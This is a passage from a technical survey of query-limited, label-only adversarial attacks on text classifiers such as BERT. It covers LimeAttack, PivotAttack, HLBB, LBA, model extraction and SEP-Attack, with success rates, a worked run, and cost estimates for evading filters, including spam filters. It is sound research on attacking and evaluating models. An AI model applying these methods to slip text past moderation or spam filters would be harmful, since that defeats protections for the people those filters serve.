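g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ

zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if a mask replaces it. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient θᵢ serves as the importance of word i. Suppose 9 of 10 copies containing "best" keep the positive label, but only 4 of 10 copies without it do. If the other masks are evenly spread, θᵢ for "best" will be about 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

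The result is a rough estimate. For a 20-word review from a two-class problem, the attacker has to estimate 21 numbers from at most 20 bits of information. More sophisticated explanation methods didn't help at 100 queries. Against a convolutional network that classifies short film reviews, Zhu and colleagues got success rates between 49.7% and 50.1% whether they used LIME, a decision tree or SHAP, another explanation method. At 2,000 queries, the alternatives did about two points better than LIME, so the small number of labels probably limited them at 100.

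Even a rough ranking of the words helps. Against BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of short film reviews, compared with 30.1% when it chose words at random. On a second set of film reviews, SST-2, the rates were 36.5% and 32.1%. Both versions used about 150 queries or fewer on average. The gain is larger than in the random-order test by Maheshwary and colleagues, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words. That allows one replacement in an 18-word review, the average length in their first dataset, so an attacker who picks the wrong word can't make up for it by changing more of them.

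At 100 queries, LimeAttack has only a small advantage over other hard-label attacks. It succeeded on 29.2% of the reviews, compared with 27.0% for the best of the others, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.067). Ranking the words still takes one query per word, so on the longest texts in these experiments, Yahoo questions averaging 151 words, the attack would typically use up all 100 queries before it could replace anything.

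Without scores, an attacker needs many more queries to reach similar success. With no query limit, LimeAttack reached 47.6% success on the film reviews with 821 queries on average, while TextFooler, which sees soft labels, reached 46.5% with 51. Zhu and colleagues also tried LIME with soft labels and found no advantage over deletion, which had nearly the same success and changed slightly fewer words. TextHacker, like the attack by Guo and colleagues, has no separate ranking stage and instead learns which words matter from earlier label flips.

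### PivotAttack

LimeAttack gives each word its own weight, so it can't represent words that matter only in combination. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of words instead. A group is a pivot set if the classifier's label almost always stays the same when those words stay in place and other words change at random. The attack then replaces the words in the pivot set.

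For a candidate set S, the retention precision is

p_S = probability that F(z) = F(x)

where z is a random variant of x that keeps every word in S and masks some of the others. The attack wants the smallest set whose retention precision exceeds a threshold τ, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.85. It starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time, always the word that gives the highest estimate.

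In their example, the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but it is below the 0.85 threshold. The attack then adds "character", and the pair passes the threshold and becomes the pivot set.

The attacker can only estimate p_S by querying random variants, and must decide which candidate sets to query more. Liang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like trying to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Each candidate set is an arm. Pulling an arm means querying one random variant that keeps the set, and the reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

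An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, chooses the arms. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for each candidate. If N pulls have given an average reward p, the bounds are the largest and smallest values q for which

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) < β/N

The quantity d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q would explain an observed rate of p. The bounds tighten as N grows. The number β controls how cautious the procedure is, and it rises slowly with the number of candidates and rounds.

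In each round, the algorithm divides the candidates into those whose estimates pass the threshold and those that don't. It samples the candidate with the lowest lower bound in the first group and the one with the highest upper bound in the second, because these are the two it is most likely to have put in the wrong group. It stops when their bounds no longer overlap by more than a tolerance ε. The theory behind KL-LUCB then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best.

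The settings used in the experiments make this guarantee almost meaningless, so in practice KL-LUCB is a rule of thumb for allocating queries. Liang and colleagues use ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, which guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen set is no more than 0.9 worse than the best on a scale from 0 to 1. The large δ also lets the attack use few queries in a preliminary step that identifies texts whose label is unlikely to flip. This step masks random words in a few copies of the text and uses β = −ln δ to compute a lower bound on how often the label is retained. If five copies all keep their label, the lower bound is 0.85^(1/5) ≈ 0.97. With a conventional δ of 0.05, the same result would give a lower bound of only 0.55.

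PivotAttack reserves up to 80% of its query budget for finding the pivot set, which can leave only 20 of 100 queries for testing replacements. That isn't enough to test the 50 synonyms of even one word, so the attack chooses the synonym that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, a comparison that needs no queries. If it runs out of pivot words before it runs out of queries, it moves on to the other words in order of their estimates.

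Even 80 queries are few for this purpose. The attack starts with five samples per candidate, and a 20-word review has 20 single-word candidates, so sampling each one separately would take 100 queries before the bandit made any choice. An attacker could use fewer queries by counting one variant toward every candidate it contains. But the Yelp reviews in these tests average 133 words, so most estimates would still rest on very little evidence when the quota ran out.

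To measure how much the pivot sets contribute, Liang and colleagues replaced them with random sets in attacks on a recurrent network, with a limit of 100 queries. Success fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on the short film reviews, so the attack with random sets still succeeded about 82% as often on Yelp and 91% as often on the film reviews. A stricter test would also let the random version use the 80 ranking queries for replacements. The original attack also allowed more changes when many queries remained. Replacing that rule with a fixed limit of 10% of the words lowered the success rates to 14.4% and 47.2%, so the rule contributed nearly as much as the pivot sets.

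A second test allowed 300 queries and removed parts of the search for the pivot set. Without the bandit, success fell from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on the film reviews. The full attack succeeded slightly less often than it did with 100 queries, despite the larger budget. Unless the two tests used different victims, differences of about a point are probably noise.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the bandit stage is "relatively query-intensive". To limit queries, the attack extends only the best set at each step. Keeping several sets might find better combinations, but it would need more queries.

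PivotAttack's retention precision also differs from deletion scoring because it measures whether a word is enough to keep the label, rather than whether the label depends on that word. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive label. Deleting one of them changes little, so deletion scoring could rank both too low. Retention precision would rank both highly, but replacing only one wouldn't flip the label because the other would still support it. The attack would then have to move on to the second word, and the leftover estimates could be useful at that step.

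In a small study, ten computer science students generally judged PivotAttack's word choices more reasonable than LimeAttack's. For a review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack picked "hard" and "resist", and LimeAttack picked "even" and "it". But a reasonable choice isn't always a good one for an attacker. Liang and colleagues say that changing "hard" and "resist" destroys the positive sentiment. If it does so for readers too, the classifier's new label is correct and the attack has failed.

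### Knowledge of the model around one text

The attacker learns from the queries roughly what a white-box attacker learns from gradients, but only for a single text. For a 20-word review, deletion scoring or LIME produces 20 numbers, which is far too few to copy the version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked, with its 110 million parameters. The attacker also can't use those numbers to predict the model's answer to a different review, since "best" may decide the label in one review and hardly matter in another that says "best avoided".

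The importance scores may become inaccurate during the attack, because TextFooler scores every word in the original text and doesn't rescore them after a replacement. Once "preferable" has replaced "best", another word may matter more than its original score suggests.

Deletion scoring takes 20,000 queries for 1,000 reviews of 20 words each. The selector that Hossam and colleagues train can rank the words in all 1,000 reviews without querying the victim model. But it learned how words relate to labels from another dataset, so its rankings don't account for the victim model's particular mistakes.

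## How are replacement words chosen when only the label is returned?

When the classifier returns only a label, an attacker can't tell a replacement that nearly works from a useless one. This problem is worst at the start of an attack. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker who starts from the original text learns little, because most synonym swaps leave its label unchanged. But swapping a few words in a text that already fools the classifier often restores the correct label. Most label-only attacks therefore first change the text crudely to flip the label, then improve it.

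### Swapping at random, then restoring

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) brought this approach to text. Its attack, which later papers call HLBB, HLA or HLGA, picks 30% of the word positions in a text at random. It then replaces those words one at a time with random synonyms, querying after each swap, and stops when the label changes.

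The synonyms are a word's 50 nearest neighbors among "counter-fitted" word vectors, minus any with a different part of speech. Ordinary word vectors put "great" close to "awful", because the two occur in similar sentences. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that synonyms are closer together and antonyms are farther apart.

HLBB then tries to restore the original words. It puts each one back on its own and queries the classifier with the result. If the label stays flipped, the replacement may be unnecessary. The attack sorts these words by how similar each restored text is to the original. It then puts them back one after another until the classifier is no longer fooled, and keeps the last text that still fooled it. This second round is necessary because undoing two replacements together may lose the flip even if undoing either one alone does not.

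A random start damages the text badly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *HQA-Attack* that it changed 39% of the words in film reviews of about 20 words, leaving a semantic similarity to the original of only 0.18. Restoration repaired much of the damage when Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT on long IMDB reviews, reducing the share of changed words from 20.1% to 6.0%.

The random start also determines whether the attack succeeds, because the later steps only improve a text that already fools the classifier. When Guo and colleagues gave five label-only attacks the same random start and 50 queries, all five had the same success rate, 90.7% on short film reviews, but they differed in how well they repaired the text.

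### Earlier ways to improve the text

After restoration, HLBB runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and makes new ones from the best. To mutate a text, it picks a replaced word and tries to restore the original word. If that makes the classifier return the original label, it queries the classifier with each synonym instead and keeps the mislabeled text most similar to the original text. To cross two texts, it takes each word at random from one or the other.

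This works well with enough queries. HLBB lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86% to 7.4% while changing 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, lowered it to 11.5% and changed 16.7% of the words. But Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, and their settings imply very large ones. One mutation can take 51 queries and the population holds 30 texts, so one generation can take about 1,500 queries, and HLBB allows up to 100 generations.

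In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, replaced the population with a single text. They describe its changes as a perturbation matrix P with one row per word. Row pᵢ is the vector of the replacement minus the vector of the original word, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. The attack tries to minimize

L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|

while keeping the label flipped. Here γᵢ is the magnitude of row i and the λs are fixed weights. The second term favors replacements close to the original words, and the third pushes whole rows to zero, which restores the originals.

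To find a direction for improvement, TextHoaxer adds a random matrix U, scaled by a small number β, to P. It converts the result into real words by taking the synonym nearest to each new vector, and inserts these into the original text, largest change first, until the label flips. If v′ is the resulting text, the estimated gradient for word i is

gᵢ = −[Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′)] / β × uᵢ

where uᵢ is row i of U. This is a gradient of the similarity score, which the attacker can compute without the victim model. The queries serve only to check that the new text is still mislabeled.

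With 1,000 queries against BERT on short film reviews, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 14.5% for HLBB. Its average similarity score was also higher, at 0.673 compared with 0.625. However, in a small human evaluation by Ye and colleagues on 20 original texts, raters ranked the two attacks equally for similarity. The gradient estimate is also noisy, because each step tests one random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions per word.

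HLBB and TextHoaxer use each label to accept or reject a text, then discard the label. TextHacker keeps a table with a weight for every word and each of its possible replacements, all starting at zero. A position's importance is the sum of its weights. The attack mostly changes positions with low importance and tends to choose words with high weights.

Suppose "grand" has replaced "great" in a mislabeled text, and the attack puts "great" back. If the text is still mislabeled, "great" gains 0.5 and "grand" loses 1, so the importance of the position falls by 0.5. If the correct label returns, "great" loses 0.5 and "grand" gains 1, so the importance rises by 0.5. Over many queries, the scores in the table show which replacements the wrong label depends on.

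TextHacker can change up to five words between queries and gives all of them the same reward, so the wrong word often gets credit after a single query. These errors should average out over the 2,000 queries that Yu and colleagues allowed, but probably not over 50. On IMDB reviews, the table mainly reduced how much of the text was changed. Removing it raised the share of changed words from 3.4% to 6.2% but lowered the success rate only from 81.5% to 79.6%.

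Two attacks from 2023 reduce the number of synonyms to test. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) samples five synonyms for a changed word and looks among them for an "anchor", a synonym that keeps the label flipped. It then considers only synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word. It queries these in order of similarity to the original word and stops at the first that keeps the label flipped. This relies on words with similar meanings having similar effects on the classifier.

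HQA-Attack, from the same group, also samples five synonyms and queries them. The one that keeps the flip and makes the text most similar to the original becomes the "transition word". The attack then samples five synonyms of the transition word and computes, without queries, how each would change the similarity. From these it estimates a direction in which to move:

u = Σ αⱼ (vⱼ − v), with αⱼ = (sⱼ − s) / Σ|sₗ − s|

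where v is the vector of the transition word and s the similarity of the text containing it, while vⱼ and sⱼ are the same quantities for sampled synonym j. A synonym that improves the similarity pulls u toward itself, and one that lowers it pushes u away. The attack then looks for a replacement that lies in this direction and keeps the flip.

HQA-Attack also restores words more carefully than HLBB. It recomputes the similarities after every restored word, because each restoration changes the text that the next one starts from. A longer version of the paper, *HQA-Attack* (2024), gives the worst case for n changed words as n(n + 1)/2 queries. A random start changes about eight words in a 20-word review, which would take up to 36 queries, and about 67 words in an IMDB review, which would take up to 2,278.

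In HQA-Attack, restoring original words reduces the share of changed words more than guiding the choice of synonyms does. Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, the full attack changed 6.3% of the words. It changed 7.9% when replacements were random instead of guided, and 19.3% without restoration. On short film reviews, guided choice reduced the rate only from 11.7% to 11.2%.

The order of the attacks changes when queries are scarce. The table shows the average share of words changed in short film reviews when Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, counting the queries for the random start. (The budgets in the SSPAttack paper appear to leave those out.)

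| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 31.0% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| LBA (Guo and colleagues, 2026) | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

HQA-Attack beats TextHoaxer at 100 and 150 queries but not at 50, perhaps because careful restoration uses up too much of a small budget.

### LBA: rejecting candidates before the query

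Guo and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks are greedy because they choose a word for one position, move on to the next and rarely reconsider, which can rule out good combinations. LBA (Low-query Budget hard-label Attack) can return to any changed position, and it discards many candidates without querying the classifier.

LBA is modeled on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution when only relative probabilities are easy to compute. The method repeatedly proposes a random change to the current candidate. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that makes the candidate more probable, and accepts one that makes it less probable with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. LBA treats better adversarial texts as more probable.

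LBA begins with a random start and restoration, as HLBB does. It then picks a random synonym for one of the positions that still differ from the original, and forms a candidate text x′ from the current text x*. Positions that match the original stay unchanged for the rest of this stage, so LBA can't replace an important word that the random start missed.

The candidate's score is the target function

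π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

A(x′) estimates how likely the change is to flip the label. If f(j) is the number of times position j has been among the changes in a mislabeled text, and the candidate changes position j, then

A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t))

where the sum runs over all positions t. The exponential makes small differences in the counts matter a great deal. One more recorded flip multiplies a position's score by 2.7, and five more multiply it by 148.

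Q measures the quality of the text:

Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 P

S is the semantic similarity to the original, and C is the reduction in the perturbation rate since the random start. G is 1 if the candidate has no more grammatical errors than the current text, and 0 otherwise. P depends on perplexity, which is higher when a language model (here GPT-2) assigns the text a lower probability. As printed, P increases with perplexity, so it would favor less fluent texts. This is presumably a sign error in the paper, and its effect would be limited because P has a weight of 0.10.

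LBA then computes the acceptance rate:

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)])

In standard Metropolis–Hastings, g(x′ | x*) is the probability of proposing x′ from x*, and the two g terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. LBA instead computes them from semantic similarity. Their ratio is exp(S(x*, x) − S(x′, x)), which is close to 1 when the two texts are about equally similar to the original.

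LBA draws a random number between 0 and β and accepts the candidate if the number is below α. The usual value of β is 1, but Guo and colleagues don't report theirs. LBA queries the victim model only if it accepts the candidate, so a rejected candidate uses some computing time but no query. If the model returns the wrong label, LBA updates the counts, tries again to restore original words, and records the text if it is the best so far.

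To see what each part contributes, Guo and colleagues ran LBA with only one half of the target function, attacking BERT on short film reviews:

| Target function | Words changed | Semantic similarity | Accepted candidates that flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 16.6% | 0.835 | 21.8% |
| Flip counts only | 19.6% | 0.828 | 30.6% |
| Both (full LBA) | 14.0% | 0.848 | 28.8% |

Adding the flip counts to the quality score raises the share of useful queries from about 22% to 29%, although most queries still return the original label. The paper lists a budget of 100 queries for this test, but the results for full LBA are identical to its 50-query results in the main comparison, so the test probably used 50.

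If it did, even the version without a quality score changed fewer words than TextHoaxer, which changed 21.6%. Part of LBA's advantage must therefore come from something both reduced versions share, such as the repeated restoration after each flip. The ablation doesn't include a version that accepts every proposal, which would have shown how much the sampling adds.

The comparison may slightly favor LBA because Guo and colleagues tuned the weights in Q on BERT and short film reviews, the same combination they report in the main comparison. With four equal weights and 100 queries, LBA changed 14.2% of the words instead of 12.4%, still fewer than the 16.2% for HQA-Attack.

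### Does the convergence guarantee mean anything after 50 queries?

Guo and colleagues point out that Metropolis–Hastings is guaranteed in theory to converge. If the process runs long enough, the share of time it spends on each candidate approaches that candidate's probability under the target function. The main condition is ergodicity, which roughly means the process can reach every candidate and doesn't get trapped in a cycle. They say LBA meets this condition as its counts accumulate.

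The guarantee does not cover the first 50 queries. With six changed positions, and 50 synonyms plus the original word at each, there are 51⁶ possible texts, or about 17.6 billion. Rejecting a candidate takes no query, so LBA can consider far more than 50 candidates, but it must use a query to accept a new one. It therefore visits at most 50 of these texts, and fewer in practice because the random start also uses queries.

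The standard theorem assumes a fixed target, but LBA's target changes whenever the counts do, so more queries wouldn't make the theorem apply. Adaptive methods can sometimes keep a guarantee, but usually only if their adjustments shrink toward zero. In LBA, the exponential in A instead makes differences between positions more extreme as the counts grow. A also depends on which position changed last, so the same text can have different scores depending on how the attack reached it. Finally, LBA makes its proposals by picking positions and synonyms at random, which the g terms don't describe.

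This matters little to an attacker, who needs one good text, not a representative sample. LBA is best understood as a random search that filters its candidates without querying the classifier and learns from past label flips. The evidence for it is experimental, as it is for PivotAttack, whose formal guarantee is also too weak to mean much at the settings used.

### A run on one sentence

This invented example shows how an attacker uses queries. The review is "a warm funny film with a great cast". A simple classifier adds up a score for each word and labels the review "positive" if the total is at least 4. "Great" and "funny" score 2 each, "warm", "comical", "grand" and "large" score 1 each, and all other words score 0, so the original total is 5. The attacker sees only the labels, not the scores or the threshold.

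| Query | Text | Label | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a warm funny film with a great cast | positive | 0 |
| 2 | a warm funny picture with a great cast | positive | 1 |
| 3 | a warm funny picture with a great troupe | positive | 2 |
| 4 | a warm comical picture with a great troupe | positive | 3 |
| 5 | a warm comical picture with a grand troupe | negative | 4 |
| 6 | a warm comical film with a grand troupe | negative | 3 |
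| 7 | a warm comical picture with a grand cast | negative | 3 |
| 8 | a warm funny picture with a grand troupe | positive | 3 |
| 9 | a warm comical film with a grand cast | negative | 2 |
| 10 | a warm comical film with a huge cast | negative | 2 |
| 11 | a warm funny film with a huge cast | negative | 1 |
| 12 | a warm funny film with a large cast | positive | 1 |

Query 1 confirms the original label, and queries 2 to 5 are the random start. The swap in query 4 lowers the total to 4, one step from the boundary, but the classifier returns the same label as it did for the useless swaps before it.

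Queries 6 to 8 each restore one original word. The text stays misclassified when "film" or "cast" is restored, but not when "funny" is. The attacker doesn't test "great" because restoring it would repeat query 4. Query 9 restores both "film" and "cast", leaving changes only at "funny" and "great".

LBA starts sampling here. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a β of 1, no g terms, flip counts that start at zero and made-up quality scores. The first proposal replaces "comical" with "laughable" and would lower the quality from 0.50 to 0.40, so α is 0.8. The random draw is 0.9, which is above α, so LBA rejects the proposal without a query. The next proposal replaces "grand" with "huge" and would lower the quality from 0.50 to 0.48, so α is 0.96. The draw is 0.3, which is below α, so LBA accepts the proposal.

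The label is still flipped in query 10, so both changed positions get a count of 1. LBA then tries again to restore "funny", which failed in query 8. The restoration works in query 11 because "huge" lowers the total further than "grand" did. Only one of the eight words is now changed, a perturbation rate of 12.5%, and the count for the position of "great" rises to 2.

LBA now considers replacing "funny" with "comic". Its position has one fewer flip, which multiplies its score by exp(−1), or 0.37, and a second change would lower the quality from 0.75 to 0.55. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.37 × 0.55/0.75 ≈ 0.27. The random draw is 0.6, so LBA rejects the proposal without using a query. Finally, it proposes "large" instead of "huge", which would improve the quality, so the acceptance rate α is 1. Query 12 shows that the text with "large" no longer changes the label, so the attacker keeps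 the text from query 11.

The run was lucky to take only 12 queries. With two positions and 50 synonyms for each, any particular word comes up once in 100 proposals on average. Unless several other words work as well as "huge", a real attack would probably need many more queries to get down to a single change.

### Starting from the original text

The alternative is to start from the original text and change as few words as possible. TextDecepter, a label-only attack from 2020, does this by looking first for the most important sentence and then for the most important word in it. LimeAttack and PivotAttack also take this approach, after using some of their queries to rank words.

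In the invented example, such an attacker could reach the same final text with one swap, but would have to find it first. The review has five content words with 50 synonyms each, so there are 250 possible single swaps. If only the swap to "huge" flips the label, finding it takes about 125 queries on average.

This approach can run out of queries quickly even with soft labels, as TextFooler did in tests by Guo and colleagues. With 50 queries against BERT on short film reviews, it succeeded on 13.7% of the texts and changed 11.4% of the words in those. The label-only attacks with a random start succeeded on 90.7% and changed between 14% and 31% of the words. Comparing the share of words changed favors TextFooler, because its average covers only the few reviews that were easy enough to flip within 50 queries.

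The comparison between the two approaches depends on how much of the text an attack may change. Yu and colleagues rejected any text with 25% or more of its words changed, and under that rule HLBB succeeded on only 65.8% of short film reviews, even with 2,000 queries. Under the 10% limit that Zhu and colleagues used, LimeAttack slightly outperformed other label-only attacks.

Starting with random replacements therefore suits an attacker who needs to flip the label and can tolerate clumsy wording. It helps much less if the attacker can change only a word or two, because most of the queries go into undoing the random changes. Undoing them also takes more queries as the text gets longer. For an IMDB review with 67 changed words, testing each restoration just once would take 67 queries.

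## Can a local copy of the classifier save queries?

The label-only attacks in the last section use all their queries on the text being altered and start over with each new text. An attacker with many texts to alter could instead use queries in advance to build a copy of the victim model. They submit a collection of texts to the victim and train a surrogate model on its answers. Because the surrogate runs on their own computer, they can attack it with full access to its gradients and no limit on queries. They then submit each altered text to the victim, which takes only one query per text. If the two models make similar mistakes, the text transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim.

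### Copying a BERT classifier

Security researchers call the copying step model extraction. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) measured how well it works on classifiers built from BERT. Developers usually build one by downloading the public BERT model, adding a small output layer and briefly training the combined model on their own labeled examples. An attacker can start from the same download and needs queries only to train the copy on the task.

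One victim was a sentiment classifier with 93.1% accuracy, trained on 67,349 examples from the SST-2 film review dataset. The attacker made the same number of queries, at a cost of about $62 at Google's prices, but used no film reviews. Some copies were trained on Wikipedia text and others on strings of random words. In the table, agreement is the share of real film reviews that the copy and the victim label the same way.

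| Texts submitted | Answers | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Soft labels | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Wikipedia | Soft labels | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia | Hard labels | 91.3% | 94.2% |

Hiding the scores made almost no difference, whereas in the earlier study it multiplied the number of queries needed to copy logistic regression models by 50. The studies measure different things, since the earlier one counted the queries needed for a nearly exact copy and this one used a large, fixed number. With Wikipedia text, a tenth of that number, about 6,700 queries, still gave an accuracy of 89.6%, and ten times that number gave no improvement. Models for harder tasks were harder to copy. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 392,702 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original only 82.2% of the time.

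A copy's agreement with the classifier on ordinary reviews probably overstates how useful the copy is for evasion, because adversarial texts are unusual. When Krishna and colleagues copied a question-answering model, the copy's agreement score was 86.6 on normal questions but 59.2 on scrambled questions like those it was trained on.

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied four BERT classifiers and then used the copies to attack the victims. Their queries were Amazon reviews or news articles, and they received soft labels in return. The attack used the copy's gradients to find the words that mattered most, then put typos into them ("egg" became "agg"). For comparison, they also ran TextFooler, which uses synonyms, against the same copies. The transfer rate is the share of the resulting texts that the victim mislabeled.

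| Victim's task | Queries | Cost at Google's prices | Accuracy: victim → copy | Transfer, typos | Transfer, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% → 88.2% | 64.9% | 34.7% |
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% → 85.3% | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| AG News topics | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% → 90.5% | 47.5% | 18.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% → 94.1% | 35.5% | 17.3% |

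The copy's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how often adversarial texts will transfer to the victim. The blog copy lost the most accuracy but had the highest transfer rate. He et al. also compared matched and mismatched versions of BERT on the news task. When the victim and the copy were both the large version, 59.3% of the typo texts transferred. When the attacker used the large version to copy the smaller one, only 37.2% transferred, although the copies were about equally accurate (91.0% and 90.7%).

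Hard labels lowered the copies' accuracy by less than three points, but they lowered the transfer rates by 8 to 15 points. Hiding the scores therefore seems to give some protection against evasion, even if Krishna and colleagues are right that it is not a viable defense against copying.

### How many texts make a copy worthwhile?

If an attacker makes N preparatory queries and then q queries on each of M texts, the average cost per text is

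(N + Mq) / M = N/M + q

5,000 preparatory queries average out to 500 per text for someone with ten texts, and half a query per text for someone with 10,000.

If a direct attack takes Q queries per text, the copy saves queries when M is greater than N / (Q − q). For example, if a direct attack takes 100 queries per text and an attack using the finished copy takes one, the blog copy starts to save queries at 72 texts and the Yelp copy at 5,253. A spammer might have that many messages, but a copy would not save queries for someone trying to get a single review past a filter.

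This comparison does not account for failures. If a share s of the texts succeeds, the attack uses (N + Mq) / (Ms) queries per success. For 1,000 blog posts and the 64.9% transfer rate, that is 8,098 queries for 649 successes, or about 12.5 queries per success. The other 351 posts would need another method. The attacker would also have to repeat at least some of the N queries if the provider replaced the model.

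N counts only queries to the victim model, so it is zero for an attacker who can download a surrogate or train one without the victim's answers. But such a surrogate may resemble the victim less than one trained on the victim's answers.

### Why adversarial texts often fail to transfer

In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well adversarial texts transfer among three kinds of classifier. Film reviews altered to fool a convolutional network lowered BERT's accuracy only from 90.4% to 85.7%, a success rate of about 5%. Reviews altered to fool BERT lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 78.0% to 57.7%, a success rate of about 26%. In *Textual Adversarial Attacking with Limited Queries*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used a recurrent network as a surrogate for BERT. Of the texts that fooled the recurrent network, 11.1% also fooled BERT on IMDB and 25.0% on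 SST-2, although the two models were trained on the same datasets.

Part of the reason is that most attacks stop as soon as the label flips. The text is then just past the surrogate's decision boundary, but it may not cross the victim's, which is in a slightly different place. An attacker can improve the odds by pushing the text further past the surrogate's boundary, which usually means changing more words, or by looking for a text that fools several different surrogates.

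Chiramal and Soh's framework, the earlier example of a gray-box attack, takes the second approach. It applies LIME, the explanation tool that LimeAttack also uses, to a surrogate to find the most influential words. The framework then replaces these words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and tests each new sentence on several public models. A sentence that fools at least half of them can then be tried on the victim model.

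There is very little evidence for this threshold. Chiramal and Soh took one sentence, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", and made 12 variants by replacing "Poor". The variants' success rate differed widely among closely related models. They fooled BERT 91% of the time, Funnel 33.3%, and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, 8.3% (one variant). None fooled DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

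They then tried the "short stability" variant, which had fooled BERT and ELECTRA but not DistilBERT, on three more models, and it fooled all three. But two of these, RoBERTa and Funnel, had already appeared in the first test, where "short" is probably the one variant that had fooled RoBERTa. The third, XLM-RoBERTa, gave the wrong label with 50.2% confidence. The paper lists successful changes to two other texts but no success rate over a dataset, so it shows that transfer can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

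### SEP-Attack

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the group that also developed HQA-Attack, tests the same idea on a larger scale. The attacker needs four models trained for the victim's task and may submit up to ten versions of each text. Hard labels are enough, because the attacker only has to see whether one of the versions worked.

For a text x with correct label y, the four surrogates together give a confidence margin

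δ(x) = Σ wₙ × (Mₙ(x, y) − max Mₙ(x, y′))

where Mₙ(x, y) is the score that surrogate n gives the correct label, the maximum is over all the wrong labels y′, and wₙ is the weight of that surrogate. A negative margin means that the surrogates, on balance, favor a wrong label. Nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four sets of weights. It picks them from a random pool by a method that favors sets that differ from each other.

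For each set of weights, the attack ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one and replaces them with the synonyms that lower the margin most. It continues until the text is at a distance of 0.2 from the original, then undoes the least useful changes until the distance is below 0.15. Ten rounds of this for each set of weights produce 40 candidates. To choose ten of them, the attack swaps a few of each candidate's replacements for similar words and computes the average margin of the resulting variants. A candidate whose variants also fool the surrogates is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

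The table gives success rates against BERT. The surrogates were two other BERT-like models, a recurrent network and a convolutional network.

| Texts | Older ensemble attack, 10 queries | HQA-Attack, 100 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 19.1% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 33.0% | 58.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 27.5% | 34.4% | 93.0% |
| IMDB reviews | 37.4% | 27.8% | 99.1% |

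The surrogates and the victim were apparently trained on the same datasets, which a real attacker might not have. But SEP-Attack also did well against models that were presumably trained on different data. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's commercial sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba's. Against GPT-3.5, used as a classifier, it succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews and 32.3% of news items.

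Two of the more elaborate parts of the method contribute little. Using random weights lowered success against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3% on AG News and from 93.0% to 89.7% on Yelp. Skipping the final selection step lowered it by less than half a point on both datasets. Most of the improvement over the older ensemble attack must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from overshooting and then restoring words, or from having many candidates to submit.

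The limit on changes may also explain the near-perfect results on long reviews. If the distance is the share of changed words, which the paper doesn't specify, the attack could replace 32 words in a 215-word review. Attacks such as TextFooler usually change about half as many, though they stop when the label flips.

### Attacks without queries

The attacker in *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) has a dataset for the victim classifier's task but no trained models for it. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on one email collection, the attacker uses a different collection. The attacker needs to know what the victim classifies, but never sees its outputs and submits only one version of each text.

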